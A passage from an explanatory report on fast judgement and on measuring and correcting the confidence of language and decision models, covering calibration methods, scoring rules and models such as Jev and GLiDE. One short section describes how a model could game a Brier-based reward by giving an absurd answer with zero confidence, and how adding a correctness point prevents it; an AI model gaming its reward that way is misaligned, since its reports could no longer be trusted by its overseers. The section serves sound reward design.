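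Shortening the clips to two seconds made no statistically significant difference. But each group had only 13 teachers, so the study could easily have missed a real difference, and the correlations for the two-second clips differed widely between university teachers (0.71) and high school teachers (0.31). A larger study by Babad, Avni-Babad and Rosenthal, *Prediction of students' evaluations from brief instances of professors' nonverbal behavior*, covered 67 courses and again found that nine-second clips could predict student ratings.

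The wider evidence shows a weaker relationship between quick judgements and outcomes. *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences* (Ambady and Rosenthal, 1992) combined 38 results from studies in which people watched or listened to someone for no more than five minutes. The average correlation was 0.39. It was 0.33 in studies with less than 30 seconds of behaviour and 0.45 in those with four to five minutes, but the difference was not statistically significant. Murphy (2014) limits the claim that short and long slices of behaviour are about equally informative to "some domains".

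The average correlation for detecting lies was 0.31. Ambady and Rosenthal note that people in such studies are rarely right more than 65% of the time, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. A quick impression can therefore be better than a guess and still be far too unreliable to justify accusing anyone.

### Choosing by one good cue

Some quick methods work well because they ignore most of the information. Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein (1996) proposed a rule called take-the-best for deciding which of two things is larger or better, such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. Someone who has heard of only one of the cities picks that one. Otherwise, the person checks cues in order of validity, meaning how often a cue points to the right city when it distinguishes between the two. The person then picks the city favoured by the first cue that distinguishes between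 them.

Suppose the cues, from most to least valid, are being the national capital, having a top football club, having a university and having a mainline station. In this invented example, neither Aldorf nor Brenheim is the capital, so the first cue doesn't help. Only Aldorf has a top football club, so the rule picks Aldorf and stops. Brenheim has a university and a mainline station, and Aldorf has neither, so someone who counted features would have picked Brenheim by two to one.

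Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested the rule in computer simulations, where it did as well as methods that combined all the cues, including multiple regression. It works best when one cue is much more informative than the rest, or when the later cues mostly repeat it. The simulations didn't test whether people think this way. Later experiments found that some people do, especially when looking up each cue costs them something, but many others keep looking after finding a cue that would settle the question.

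### Forecasting rain and diagnosing pneumonia

Feedback may also help people learn how much confidence to have. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler (1977) compared American weather forecasters' stated chances of rain with how often it rained, and the two matched closely. Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead (1981) asked physicians to estimate the probability of pneumonia in about 1,500 patients with coughs and checked the estimates against chest X-rays. The estimates were far too high. Even when physicians put the probability at nearly 90%, only about one patient in five had pneumonia.

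A forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained and then makes the same kind of forecast again, while a physician may never learn what happened to a patient who went home with a cough. This difference in feedback fits Kahneman and Klein's account, but the two studies can't show that it caused their different results, because the jobs differ in other ways. Rain is common, while few of the coughing patients had pneumonia. Forecasters also have statistical forecasts to work from, and physicians may lean towards a diagnosis that would be dangerous to miss.

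### The feeling of rightness

Valerie Thompson and colleagues (2011) studied what makes people stop thinking once they have an answer. Participants answered each reasoning problem twice. They first gave the answer that came to mind and rated how right it felt, then took as long as they liked before giving a final answer. When the first answer felt right, they spent less time reconsidering it and were less likely to change it. Quick answers tended to feel more right, but the feeling was a poor guide to whether an answer was correct.

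Later work suggests that the feeling is somewhat sensitive to error. Wim De Neys and colleagues (2013) found that people who answered "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem were less confident than when they answered a version without the trap. They seem to have had some sense that something was wrong, but not enough to make them check.

A firm that accepts every label above a certain confidence level uses the model's confidence to decide which labels nobody needs to check. If the model is most confident about answers that merely look familiar, nobody will review its worst mistakes.

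### Questions to ask about a task

This research suggests four questions to ask before acting on a machine's quick answer. They overlap with Kahneman and Klein's conditions for replacing judgement with a formula. The formula's users need to know which variables matter, have a reliable measure of the outcome and many similar cases, and expect conditions to stay much the same. The benefit must also justify the cost of building the formula.

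*Are the cues in the input?* One fire commander walked onto a factory roof, felt that it was spongy and ordered his crew off. A model that sorts messages can't gather more information this way. If a customer writes only "It's happened again" and the model can't see the earlier message that would identify the right department, it has to guess.

Quick judgement is better suited to tasks whose rules are stable. If a firm merges its billing and refunds departments, labels that were right for customer messages before the merger become wrong, even though customers write exactly as they did before. Fraud detection is harder still, because fraudsters change their behaviour once they learn what gives them away.

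*Did the system learn from outcomes of this kind?* A model trained on clerks' past labels has learned to predict what clerks would do, including their mistakes. The firm may care more about whether the chosen department solved the customer's problem. Similarly, the students' impressions in the teaching study predicted popularity, but nobody measured learning. The firm therefore needs to find out what the training data recorded, as well as how much there was.

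*Does the answer need several steps of computation?* The bat-and-ball problem is easy for anyone who writes down the sums, and people get it wrong by answering before they do them. Working out the refund on three partly returned, discounted orders is similar. A quick guess can be a plausible amount and still be wrong.

The table applies the questions to four invented tasks at the firm that sorts 10,000 messages a day.

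| Task | Are the cues in the message? | Is the rule stable? | Did the system learn from outcomes? | Does it need several steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a department | Usually | Until the firm reorganises | Yes, if the firm recorded corrected labels | No |
| Calculate a refund on three orders | Only if the order details are attached | Yes, while the refund policy lasts | Yes, if the firm kept audited refunds | Yes |
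| Predict whether the customer will leave within a year | Few of them | No, because prices and competitors change | Only from customers it tracked for a year | Not necessarily |
| Decide whether a customer is lying about a broken parcel | Few of them | No, because liars adapt | Rarely, because the firm seldom finds out | Not necessarily |

Choosing a department is the task best suited to a quick answer. For the refund, the firm could have the model extract the prices and leave the arithmetic to ordinary software. A forecast of which customers will leave might still help the firm decide whom to send a discount, since a wrong guess would cost little. A guess about who is lying would be a poor reason to refuse a claim. The firm can't tell from the answers how accurate the model is, so it still has to test the model on the firm's own messages.

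### How far the comparison with people goes

Neither people nor machines can learn a pattern that isn't there, but both can still give an answer without a sound basis. Both can also be good at one task and poor at a closely related one. For example, the decision model Jev did far better at sorting user requests than at sorting texts by emotion, though poor reference labels may explain part of the gap.

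Machines have an advantage when cues are weak. People have trouble noticing faint regularities and apply them unevenly, while a formula can use them the same way in every case. In a review of 136 comparisons by Grove and colleagues (2000), mostly in psychology and medicine, formulas did better than clinicians in 63, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8. Kahneman and Klein add that formulas do better in very predictable settings, where people fail mainly because their attention lapses. A task that is too irregular for human intuition may still suit a machine if its users can tolerate many errors. However, a faulty formula will repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases because it is applied consistently, and the people supervising it may become less watchful.

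People are often more likely than a model to notice that a case is strange. The commander in the burning house didn't know where the fire was, but he could tell that his expectations had failed, and he could leave. A model that has to choose from a fixed list may have no suitable answer for a message unlike any it has seen, unless its user adds an option such as "none of these". Tasks that people find easy can also be hard for a model, so a model's limits have to be found by testing, not inferred from a person's.

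A model's record is easier to examine than a person's. Kahneman had to wait for the training school's results to learn how good his assessments of officers were. If a firm has thousands of old messages with correct labels, it can run its model on them in an afternoon and compare the model's confidence with the labels. The firm should therefore test the confidence figure before using it, rather than ignore it because of the warning against trusting a person's feeling of certainty.

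Deußer and colleagues call Jev a "System One" model, a term from psychology that fits the speed of its answers. System 1 is automatic, almost effortless mental activity, such as recognising a friend's voice. System 2 is deliberate work, such as multiplying 17 by 24, and includes checking one's own thinking.

But System 1 produces both the nurse's correct alarm and the student's "10 cents", so we can't judge an answer's reliability from the label "System 1". Human experts also seldom rely on System 1 alone. In Klein's model, they use System 1 to recognise the situation and System 2 to imagine how the action would turn out. He thinks pattern matching alone would be too risky, because it sometimes suggests flawed options. A decision model supplies only the quick suggestion, so its user has to arrange any further checking separately.

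## How a first-pass answer gets a confidence figure

Two systems can each label a message "billing" with a confidence of 0.9 but reach that figure differently. One may have written "90%" as text, the way it writes any other words, while the other may have calculated 0.9 from the scores it gave each department. The method affects the resources needed to produce the figure, who can obtain it and how it tends to go wrong.

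### Reading the probabilities of the options

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each run through the network, called a forward pass, produces a score for every token that could come next. Writing a sentence takes one pass per token, but choosing from a list can take a single pass. The software builds a prompt from the message, the question and a lettered list of options, and ends the prompt just before the answer's letter. It then reads the scores for the option letters instead of having the model write an answer.

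A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If z<sub>k</sub> is the score of option k and there are K options,

p<sub>k</sub> = exp(z<sub>k</sub>) / [exp(z<sub>1</sub>) + … + exp(z<sub>K</sub>)]

Suppose a message scores 2 for billing, 1 for technical support and 0 for sales. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The answer is "billing", with a confidence of 0.67.

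The probabilities for the three departments add up to 1 whatever the message is about, even if it's a job application. Deleting "sales" from the list would raise billing to 0.73, although the message hasn't changed.

*AnyJev Technical Report* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that reads decisions from ordinary open models in this way. The software also records the total probability the model gave to the listed letters before rescaling, because a low total means the model wasn't about to answer at that point. For one model, a mistake in the prompt format reduced this total to 0.000, but the answers still looked plausible.

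The order of the options can change a model's answer. On two tasks with 20 options, reversing the list changed about 33% of answers, averaged over eleven models. Models also favour some labels regardless of the input, such as "Yes" over "No". AnyJev corrects for order by rotating the list until every option has been in every position, then averaging the logarithms of each option's probabilities. If each position adds a fixed amount to the score of the option listed there, every option receives each amount once, so the amounts cancel out when the options are compared.

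After this correction, reversing the list still changed 14% of answers on one task and 18% on the other, so the bias is somewhat more complex than the correction allows for. Accuracy rose by 7.2 and 5.9 percentage points, but a question with 20 options now needed 20 passes. In two of four tests, the researchers could stop after about half the passes and show that this would rarely change the answer. The confidence figures remained badly calibrated until the researchers adjusted them using labelled examples.

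Another problem, as Tang and Zheng point out, is that a model's most probable letter can differ from the answer it would give if allowed to write.

### Asking for a percentage

Asking the model for a percentage along with its answer takes the least computation. It adds only a few tokens, works with any model that writes text and doesn't require access to the scores. However, the percentage can be almost useless.

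Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tested Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, on 1,000 trivia questions. The model got 57.2% right but stated near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, counting ties as half. The stated percentages scored 0.554, where chance is 0.5. A measure of how widely the model had spread its probability over possible first tokens scored 0.701 on the same questions.

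Cacioli then tried to train the model to state better percentages. The model answered each of 2,000 other questions ten times, and was trained to give a percentage based on how many of the ten answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The planned version of the experiment used only questions where the most common answer was right, so nearly all the training percentages were high, and the AUROC fell to 0.509.

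When Cacioli included the other questions, it rose to 0.774. The model now almost always stated its confidence as 5% or 95%, and the answers it marked 95% were right 77.1% of the time. Its overall accuracy also fell to 49.7%. This second version wasn't part of the registered plan and needs repeating, but the two results suggest that a model can't learn when to state low confidence from examples that are nearly all confident.

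### Asking whether the answer is true

The software can show the model its own answer and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The probability of A, read from the scores as before, is called P(True). This method takes one more forward pass and, unlike the option method, works for answers the model has written in its own words. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) credits it to Kadavath and colleagues, who found it fairly well calibrated for large models on many tasks.

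The model judging the answer has the same knowledge as the model that wrote it, so if it has learned the wrong date for a battle, it may well label that date as true. P(True) also comes from a choice between two labels, so any general bias toward "true" over "false" will distort it.

### Counting repeated answers

Another method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words, and count how often the most common answer appears. If seven answers out of ten are "billing", the confidence is 0.7. This method doesn't need access to the scores, but ten answers cost about ten times as much as one. For written answers, the software must count "Rockwell" and "Norman Rockwell" as the same answer.

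Agreement can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. In Cacioli's 2,000 training questions, all ten answers were right for 963 questions and all ten were wrong for 729. If all ten wrong answers match, the mistake gets a confidence of 1. Cacioli reports an AUROC of 0.999 for ten samples, but calculated it by counting how many samples matched the known correct answer, which a user doesn't have. Ghosh and colleagues measured a roughly twofold advantage over stated confidence, which is a fairer guide to what agreement can do.

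### Training a classifier on the model's activations

While a model processes text, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can save the activations for questions with known answers and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether the model's answer is right. A typical probe multiplies each number by a fitted weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

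A probe adds almost nothing to the running cost, but it requires labelled answers and access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't give. Cacioli's probes scored between 0.619 and 0.837, depending on the layer and token they read. The main probe, chosen in advance, scored 0.805. So the small model's activations held much better information than the percentages it wrote, which were near-certain for almost every answer.

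A probe trained on one kind of question may do poorly on another. It may also have learned to detect something that merely tends to accompany right answers.

### What the different figures measure

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested whether models use an internal confidence signal to decide whether to answer. They gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded the option probabilities and the models' stated confidence. They then repeated the questions with an added option to decline. Confidence in the first round predicted which questions a model would decline, with an effect about ten times as large as those of the alternative explanations they tested.

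To test whether confidence caused this behaviour, the researchers changed the activations of one model, Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activations on 25 questions where it was confident, subtracted the average for 25 where it wasn't, and added the difference to its activations while it processed new questions. The model then declined less often, and it declined more often when they subtracted the difference instead.

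Stated confidence was worse than the option probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. But in all four models, it helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after the researchers controlled for the option probabilities. A stated "90%" may therefore partly reflect how readily the model commits to an answer, as well as how likely the answer is to be right. Each measure seems to capture only part of the internal signal. The experiment used multiple-choice questions and models such as GPT-4o, which are well behind the best systems of 2026, so newer models may differ.

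Tran compared four confidence measures in the same conversations with the open model Qwen2.5-7B. When a user repeatedly asked the model to answer again, its stated confidence fell even though its accuracy hardly changed. A measure based on the probability of the answer's wording often rose. P(True) barely moved with these repeated requests, but it fell by an average of 0.85 when the user proposed a plausible wrong answer and the model switched to it from a right one.

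Tran's probe behaved differently again. Its score rose for 79 of the 80 questions on which the model repeated a wrong answer, so it seemed to track whether the model would keep an answer, not whether the answer was true. Of the five other models, only Llama-3-8B supported this result. Still, the four measures can't all estimate the same thing if they move in different directions in one conversation. If the firm replaces stated percentages with option probabilities, it can't assume that 0.9 is still a safe threshold for accepting a label.

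### Decision models

Decision models such as Jev produce a probability for each option, for other software to act on. According to Tang and Zheng, the user can set new options with each request, and the model answers several questions about the same material without using one answer to reach another.

TypeSafe AI released Jev in early access on 15 September 2026. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), the company's founder says Jev has a new architecture and was trained with a method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. TypeSafe hasn't published the architecture, the training data or the reward used in training, so outsiders can't check how Jev works. *Jev's Architecture Unmasked* (Hume, 2026) uses the results of 10,000 requests to make an informed guess that Jev is probably a pretrained language model with its text output replaced by a direct readout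 of probabilities.

Users can ask Jev to choose among named options, rate something on a scale or give the probability that a statement is true. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) includes one request about a customer whose payouts kept failing. Jev gave a probability of 0.97 that billing was the right department, 0.89 that the customer needed a reply that day and 0.07 that the customer wanted a refund. On a four-level frustration scale, it gave "Frustrated" a probability of 0.66 and reported an average level of 2.34. That average is correct if the levels are numbered 0 to 3 and the remaining 0.34 is on "Angry" (2 × 0.66 + 3 × 0.34 = 2.34).

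All four answers came back in 0.45 seconds. Jev's listed price is $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output. If each of the firm's 10,000 daily messages needed 1,000 tokens, labelling them all would cost 42 cents a day.

Because Jev answers each question separately, its answers can contradict one another. It might give a high probability to both "the customer wants a refund" and "the customer wants only a replacement". The firm can avoid this by combining them into one question with two options. If a question depends on an earlier answer, the firm can send it in a second request. Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* gives an example in which software first checks whether a customer wants a refund and, if the confidence is above 85%, sends a second question about how the customer wants to receive it.

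Almeida writes that Jev can't hallucinate. Jev can't return an option that isn't on the list, but it can still choose the wrong one. He also says "calibrated" means that higher confidence goes with higher accuracy, but that is discrimination, not calibration. For choices and ratings, Jev also returns a separate confidence value. AI Engineer explains that this value summarises how concentrated the probabilities are, so it isn't independent evidence that the answer is right.

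Jev reports probabilities only in steps of 0.01. Tang and Zheng cite a study in which none of its 2.4 million answers was below 0.01, so its users can't tell a risk of 1 in 100 from a risk of 1 in 1,000. Calibration can also depend on how the user asks. In another study they cite, asking Jev for a separate probability for each option and rescaling the results gave much better calibration than asking it to choose among the options.

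### How GLiDE works

More is public about GLiDE, a family of decision models from the company Fastino. The paper *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, November 2026) describes their design, and the models have been released. Fastino started from Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model with 64 layers, and made two changes to it.

The first change was to how the model reads. In an ordinary language model, each token can use information only from the tokens before it, because later ones don't exist yet when the model is writing. A decision model has the whole prompt from the start, but if it reads only forwards, it processes the message before the question and option A before option B. Allahyar and colleagues changed 16 of the layers to let every token use information from every other token, which is called bidirectional attention. The other 48 layers still read from left to right, which limits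 the computation needed for long documents. After this change, the model can no longer write text.

The second change replaced the original model's outputs, which scored about 248,000 possible tokens, with 255 outputs, one for each option code. GLiDE takes its scores from the last position in the prompt, discards those for codes the user didn't offer, and applies softmax to the remaining scores.

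These changes may matter less than the training. In a small comparison, removing the restriction on attention improved the overall score slightly and made the model less sensitive to changes in format, but chance differences between training runs could produce gains of that size. Drex Max, a rival built from the same model with the same two changes but different training, scored about five points lower on a public ranking.

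GLiDE's training is meant to give it some of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning without the delay. A teacher model answers each training question directly, and its probabilities for the options are q<sub>direct</sub>. It also answers after writing out its reasoning, which gives q<sub>think</sub>. The target that GLiDE learns to imitate is

q = ½(q<sub>think</sub> + q<sub>direct</sub>) if the teacher's direct confidence is below 0.8

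q = q<sub>direct</sub> if it is 0.8 or more

If the teacher gives "refund" 0.60 at first and 0.90 after reasoning, the target is 0.75. If the first figure were 0.85, the target would stay at 0.85, even if reasoning led the teacher to a different option. This rule alone therefore wouldn't correct the teacher's confident mistakes, but GLiDE also learns from the correct answers.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

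Suppose a model gives an answer that has a probability p of being right and reports a confidence of r. Let y be 1 if the answer turns out to be right and 0 if it is wrong. A reward based on the Brier score is 1 − (r − y)². On average, the model earns

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

Only the last term depends on r, and it is smallest when r = p, so the model scores highest on average by reporting the true probability. If p is 0.7, reporting 0.7 scores 0.79 on average, while reporting 0.99 scores about 0.71 and reporting 0.5 scores 0.75. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

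If a model receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its average reward is the probability that its answer is right, whatever confidence it reports. The reward therefore doesn't favor reporting 70% over 99%.

When the model also chooses the answer, it could exploit the Brier reward by giving an absurd answer with a confidence of 0, earning the full reward for correctly predicting that it was wrong. Adding one point for each right answer prevents this. An honest report then earns 1 + p² on average, where p is the probability that the answer is right, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that probability.

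At least two open decision models include a Brier term in their training, according to Tang and Zheng. Cacioli notes that Li and colleagues (2025) used a similar objective, called ConfTuner, to improve the confidence that language models state in words. TypeSafe has not disclosed Jev's reward, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is proper.

GLiDE's training combines another proper rule, based on the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct option, with a term for matching the target probabilities. The weights are 0.3 for the rule and 0.7 for matching the targets. Suppose that among questions GLiDE can't tell apart, "refund" is correct 60% of the time, but the targets put it at 80%. The best probability for GLiDE to report under this training is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 80% = 74%, which keeps most of the targets' overconfidence. To limit this in the last stage of training, Allahyar and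 colleagues combined several teachers, gave more weight to those whose probabilities fitted the correct answers, and replaced the targets when the teachers agreed on a wrong option. They report good calibration on a ranking that others scored.

Even a perfect reward calibrates a model only on the kinds of questions it trained on. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, points out that Jev gives the same input the same probability at any two companies, although the mix of messages they receive may differ. Suppose both receive messages that Jev rates 0.7 likely to be spam. If 85% of those messages are spam at one company and 50% at the other, 0.7 is wrong for both, and no single probability could be right for both. Molas therefore advises users to treat Jev's probabilities as scores and adjust them with their own labelled examples.

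### Longer text and code

A draft reply to a customer may contain 20 factual claims. If each has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole draft is right is only 36%. If the errors always occur together, perhaps because the model misread the order number, the chance is 95%. A reader who sees only a single figure for the draft can't tell which case applies or which claim to check.

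Software can divide the draft into claims that can each be true or false and get a confidence figure for each. For a draft with 20 claims, asking for P(True) for each one takes 20 more passes. The software can also turn each claim into a question, ask it ten times and count the answers that agree with the draft. That takes 200 runs, and the software must recognise when differently worded answers mean the same thing.

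A measure that takes less computation is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. For a phrase of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, it is 0.71. But a token can have a low probability because the model could have worded the same fact in many other ways. Tran also found that this measure could rise simply because the model was repeating itself.

Decision models can also check claims. The firm could give Jev the customer's order history and ask whether the history supports each sentence of the draft. Almeida lists checking other models' output among Jev's uses. Tang and Zheng report that Jev's confidence was much less informative when Jev had no reference text to compare an answer with. The method therefore works better for "your parcel left on Tuesday", which the order history can confirm, than for a claim about consumer law with no source attached.

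Narrower questions can also help with code. Tech Trenches' *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can’t Write a Sentence* reports a test in which an engineer used Jev to judge whether 130 computer commands were safe to run. Splitting one broad question into several specific ones and combining the answers with ordinary software cut false alarms from 14.5% to 1.8%. The engineer put together the commands by hand and didn't try the same method with a conventional classifier, so the result shows little about how well the method would work elsewhere.

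Because working code can still be insecure, a program needs separate figures for whether it runs, whether it does what the user asked and whether it is secure. Tests can often settle the first question without a confidence figure. For questions that tests can't settle, each function can have its own figure, but the program may need every function to be correct. If one function has a 95% chance of being correct and another has a 90% chance, the chance that both are correct is between 85% and 90%, and they may still fail to work together.

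## How to measure whether confidence can be relied on

To judge how far to trust a model's confidence, a firm needs a sample of its own cases with known correct answers. It compares the stated confidence with the share of answers that were right, corrects the confidence if the two differ, and repeats the comparison on cases not used in the correction. The calculations are quick. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, needed 130 lines of code and about 21 milliseconds to test and correct Laya, a small open decision model, and they describe labelling the cases as the real work.

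### Collecting the cases

The sample should be a random draw from the messages the model will handle. Complaints make a poor sample because they include only the errors that customers noticed, and a sample of messages that clerks found easy to label will make the model look better than it is. Whoever records the correct department should do so without seeing the model's choice.

The firm also has to decide which number to test. Laya returns the probability of its chosen option and a second figure, also named "confidence", that measures how concentrated the probabilities are. On 1,040 questions, Laya was right 68.8% of the time, while the first figure averaged 0.718 and the second only 0.469. Both ranked the answers about equally well. Jev's separate confidence value can mislead in the same way. According to Deußer and colleagues, Jev's documentation defines it as (Kp − 1)/(K − 1), where p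 is the highest probability and K is the number of options. If Jev is choosing among three departments and the most likely one has a probability of 0.70, the "confidence" is 0.55.

Some answers will be unusable, so the firm should decide in advance how to count them. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on four-option questions and treated a refusal as a random guess made with 25% confidence. Leaving refusals out would have made the models that refused most often on difficult questions look better than they were.

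### The reliability diagram and ECE

The next step is to group the answers by stated confidence, often into 10 or 15 bands of equal width. A reliability diagram plots each group as a point, with its average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The firm that sorts 10,000 messages has three points, at (0.99, 0.98), (0.92, 0.88) and (0.70, 0.55). All are below the diagonal, the last one far below.

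The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

ECE = Σ<sub>b</sub> w<sub>b</sub> |c<sub>b</sub> − a<sub>b</sub>|

Here w<sub>b</sub> is the share of all answers in band b, c<sub>b</sub> is their average confidence and a<sub>b</sub> is the share that are right. For the firm, the ECE is 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.061, or 6.1 percentage points. This equals the difference between the model's average confidence (88.2%) and its accuracy (82.1%) because the model is overconfident in every band. If it were underconfident in some bands, the gaps would partly cancel in that difference but not in the ECE.

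Confidence scores can have a low ECE and still be useless, like those of the forecaster who always says "30%". If the firm's model gave every label a confidence of 0.82, its ECE would fall to 0.001, but the firm could no longer use the scores to tell band A from band C.

### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score is harder to game. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. If every answer in a band has confidence c and a share a of them are right, the band's score is a(1 − a) + (c − a)².

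| Band | Share of messages | Gap between confidence and accuracy | Brier score as stated | Brier score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.01 | 0.0197 | 0.0196 |
| B | 30% | 0.04 | 0.1072 | 0.1056 |
| C | 30% | 0.15 | 0.2700 | 0.2475 |
| All | 100% | 0.061 | 0.121 | 0.114 |

The last column shows the score if the firm replaces each band's confidence with its measured accuracy. Correcting even a large overstatement in band C improves the total by only 0.007. Splitting the score into three parts explains why:

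Brier = Σ<sub>b</sub> w<sub>b</sub>(c<sub>b</sub> − a<sub>b</sub>)² − Σ<sub>b</sub> w<sub>b</sub>(a<sub>b</sub> − a)² + a(1 − a)

In this formula, a is the accuracy over all messages. The first part is the calibration error, which is 0.007 for the firm. The second part, called resolution, measures how much accuracy differs between bands. It is 0.033, and it lowers the score because these differences make the confidence informative. The third part is 0.147, the score a forecaster would get by giving every message a confidence of 0.821, the overall accuracy. The total is 0.007 − 0.033 + 0.147 = 0.121. Recalibration can remove only the calibration error, which would lower the score to 0.114. To go lower, the firm needs a more accurate model or one whose confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones.

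The Brier score can be computed without grouping answers into bands by confidence, but estimating its calibration part takes some grouping or smoothing, because that part depends on how often answers with similar confidence are right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) prefers the calibration part to expected calibration error (ECE) on the grounds that it needs no bands. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) approximates it with the squared gaps between the points and the diagonal on a calibration plot.

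Brier scores are comparable only when computed on the same cases. A model that is always wrong at a confidence of 0.42 scores about 0.18, which looks good next to the firm's 0.121. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that Llama 3 had its worst ECE in Chinese (0.419) but nearly its best Brier score outside English, possibly for a similar reason. The paper advises against interpreting either measure where accuracy is no better than chance.

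### Ranking and the cost of accepting more

AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks right labels above wrong ones. The firm's model gives 8,210 right labels and 1,790 wrong ones a day. If someone draws one of each at random, the right label has the higher confidence 69.9% of the time and the two tie 23.8% of the time. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.82, which is close to the model's accuracy only by coincidence. Correcting the three confidence figures doesn't change the AUROC, because the bands stay in the same order.

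The firm can't work out from an AUROC of 0.82 alone how many errors it would let through. To find out, it can sort the answers from most to least confident, accept them from the top, and plot the error rate among accepted answers against coverage, the share of answers accepted. Researchers call this a risk-coverage curve.

| Accepted without a check | Coverage | Wrong labels accepted a day | Accepted error rate |
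|---|---|---|---|
| Band A | 40% | 80 | 2.0% |
| Bands A and B | 70% | 440 | 6.3% |
| All bands | 100% | 1,790 | 17.9% |

If confidence carried no information, the curve would be flat at 17.9%. With a perfect ranking, the firm could accept 82.1% of the labels without an error. The error rate at the coverage the firm wants is more helpful than the area under the curve, which papers often use as a summary (a smaller area is better). The area depends on accuracy as well as ranking, and it averages over levels of coverage that the firm would never use.

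### How many labels are enough

All these figures come from a sample, so they are uncertain. If the error rate is e and the firm has n labelled cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √[e(1 − e)/n]

Suppose the firm checks 100 messages from band B and finds 12 errors. The margin of error is about 6 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 18%. Halving the margin requires checking four times as many messages, so reducing it to 2 points takes about 1,000.

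The formula fails when errors are rare. For two errors in 100, it gives a range of −0.7% to 4.7%, but an error rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives 0.6% to 7.0%. Even if 100 checks find no errors, the true rate could still be about 3%. To accept band A on the basis of a 2% error rate, a firm therefore needs many more than 100 labels from that band. It can draw the same number from each band, as long as it weights the results by each band's share of daily messages when calculating overall figures.

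ECE also tends to overstate calibration error in small samples, because chance moves a band's measured accuracy up or down and both directions count as error. If a band is perfectly calibrated at 0.88, the gap measured on 100 labels will still average about 2.6 points. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) drew random subsets from 771 test sentences and found an average ECE of 0.263 with 50 sentences and 0.240 with 500. The standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008, though some of that fall is artificial because subsets of 500 out of 771 overlap heavily. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) applied a stricter relative of ECE to data with known probabilities and found that even the true probabilities had a positive measured error at every sample size.

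The firm can use simulation to work out how much ECE to expect from chance. It assumes that the stated confidences in its sample are exactly right, so that an answer given 0.92 has a 92% chance of being right. A computer then draws random results from those probabilities and calculates the ECE, thousands of times. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, did this for a model that reads reports of medical trials. In 95% of 5,000 simulated tests with 1,218 questions each, a perfectly calibrated model had an ECE of 0.018 or less. The real model's ECE was 0.017, which chance alone could produce. For one group of only 25 questions, Khan and Misri put the corresponding limit at 0.20, so a test that small could miss serious miscalibration.

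### Correcting the confidence figures

The simplest correction, histogram binning, replaces each band's stated confidence with its measured accuracy, as in the table above. Three other standard methods fit a curve to the labelled cases.

*Temperature scaling* divides the model's scores z by a single number T before softmax turns them into probabilities:

p<sub>k</sub> = exp(z<sub>k</sub>/T) / [exp(z<sub>1</sub>/T) + … + exp(z<sub>K</sub>/T)]

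In the earlier example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 gave probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Dividing the scores by T = 2 changes the probabilities to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. A T above 1 lowers the top probability, and a T below 1 raises it. The software picks the T that minimises the log loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the correct option. If a service returns only probabilities, their logarithms can be used as the scores. Dividing every score by the same positive number never changes which option scores highest, so the answers and their accuracy stay the same.

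Adjusting a model's confidence with a single number is sometimes enough. Li compared temperature scaling, which uses one number, T, with three more flexible methods on cases set aside for the comparison, and temperature scaling did best. With T = 1.34, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) on new questions fell from 0.037 to 0.017, though Li gives no margin of error for that change.

The firm's model is harder to correct. For simplicity, suppose that each message could go to only two departments. A temperature of about 1.2 corrects bands A and B almost exactly, but it lowers band C's confidence only from 0.70 to 0.67, although just 55% of that band's labels are right. A temperature of 4.2 corrects band C but lowers band A's confidence too far, to 0.75.

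*Platt scaling* adds a second number. It fits an S-shaped curve to the results,

p = 1 / (1 + exp[−(αs + β)])

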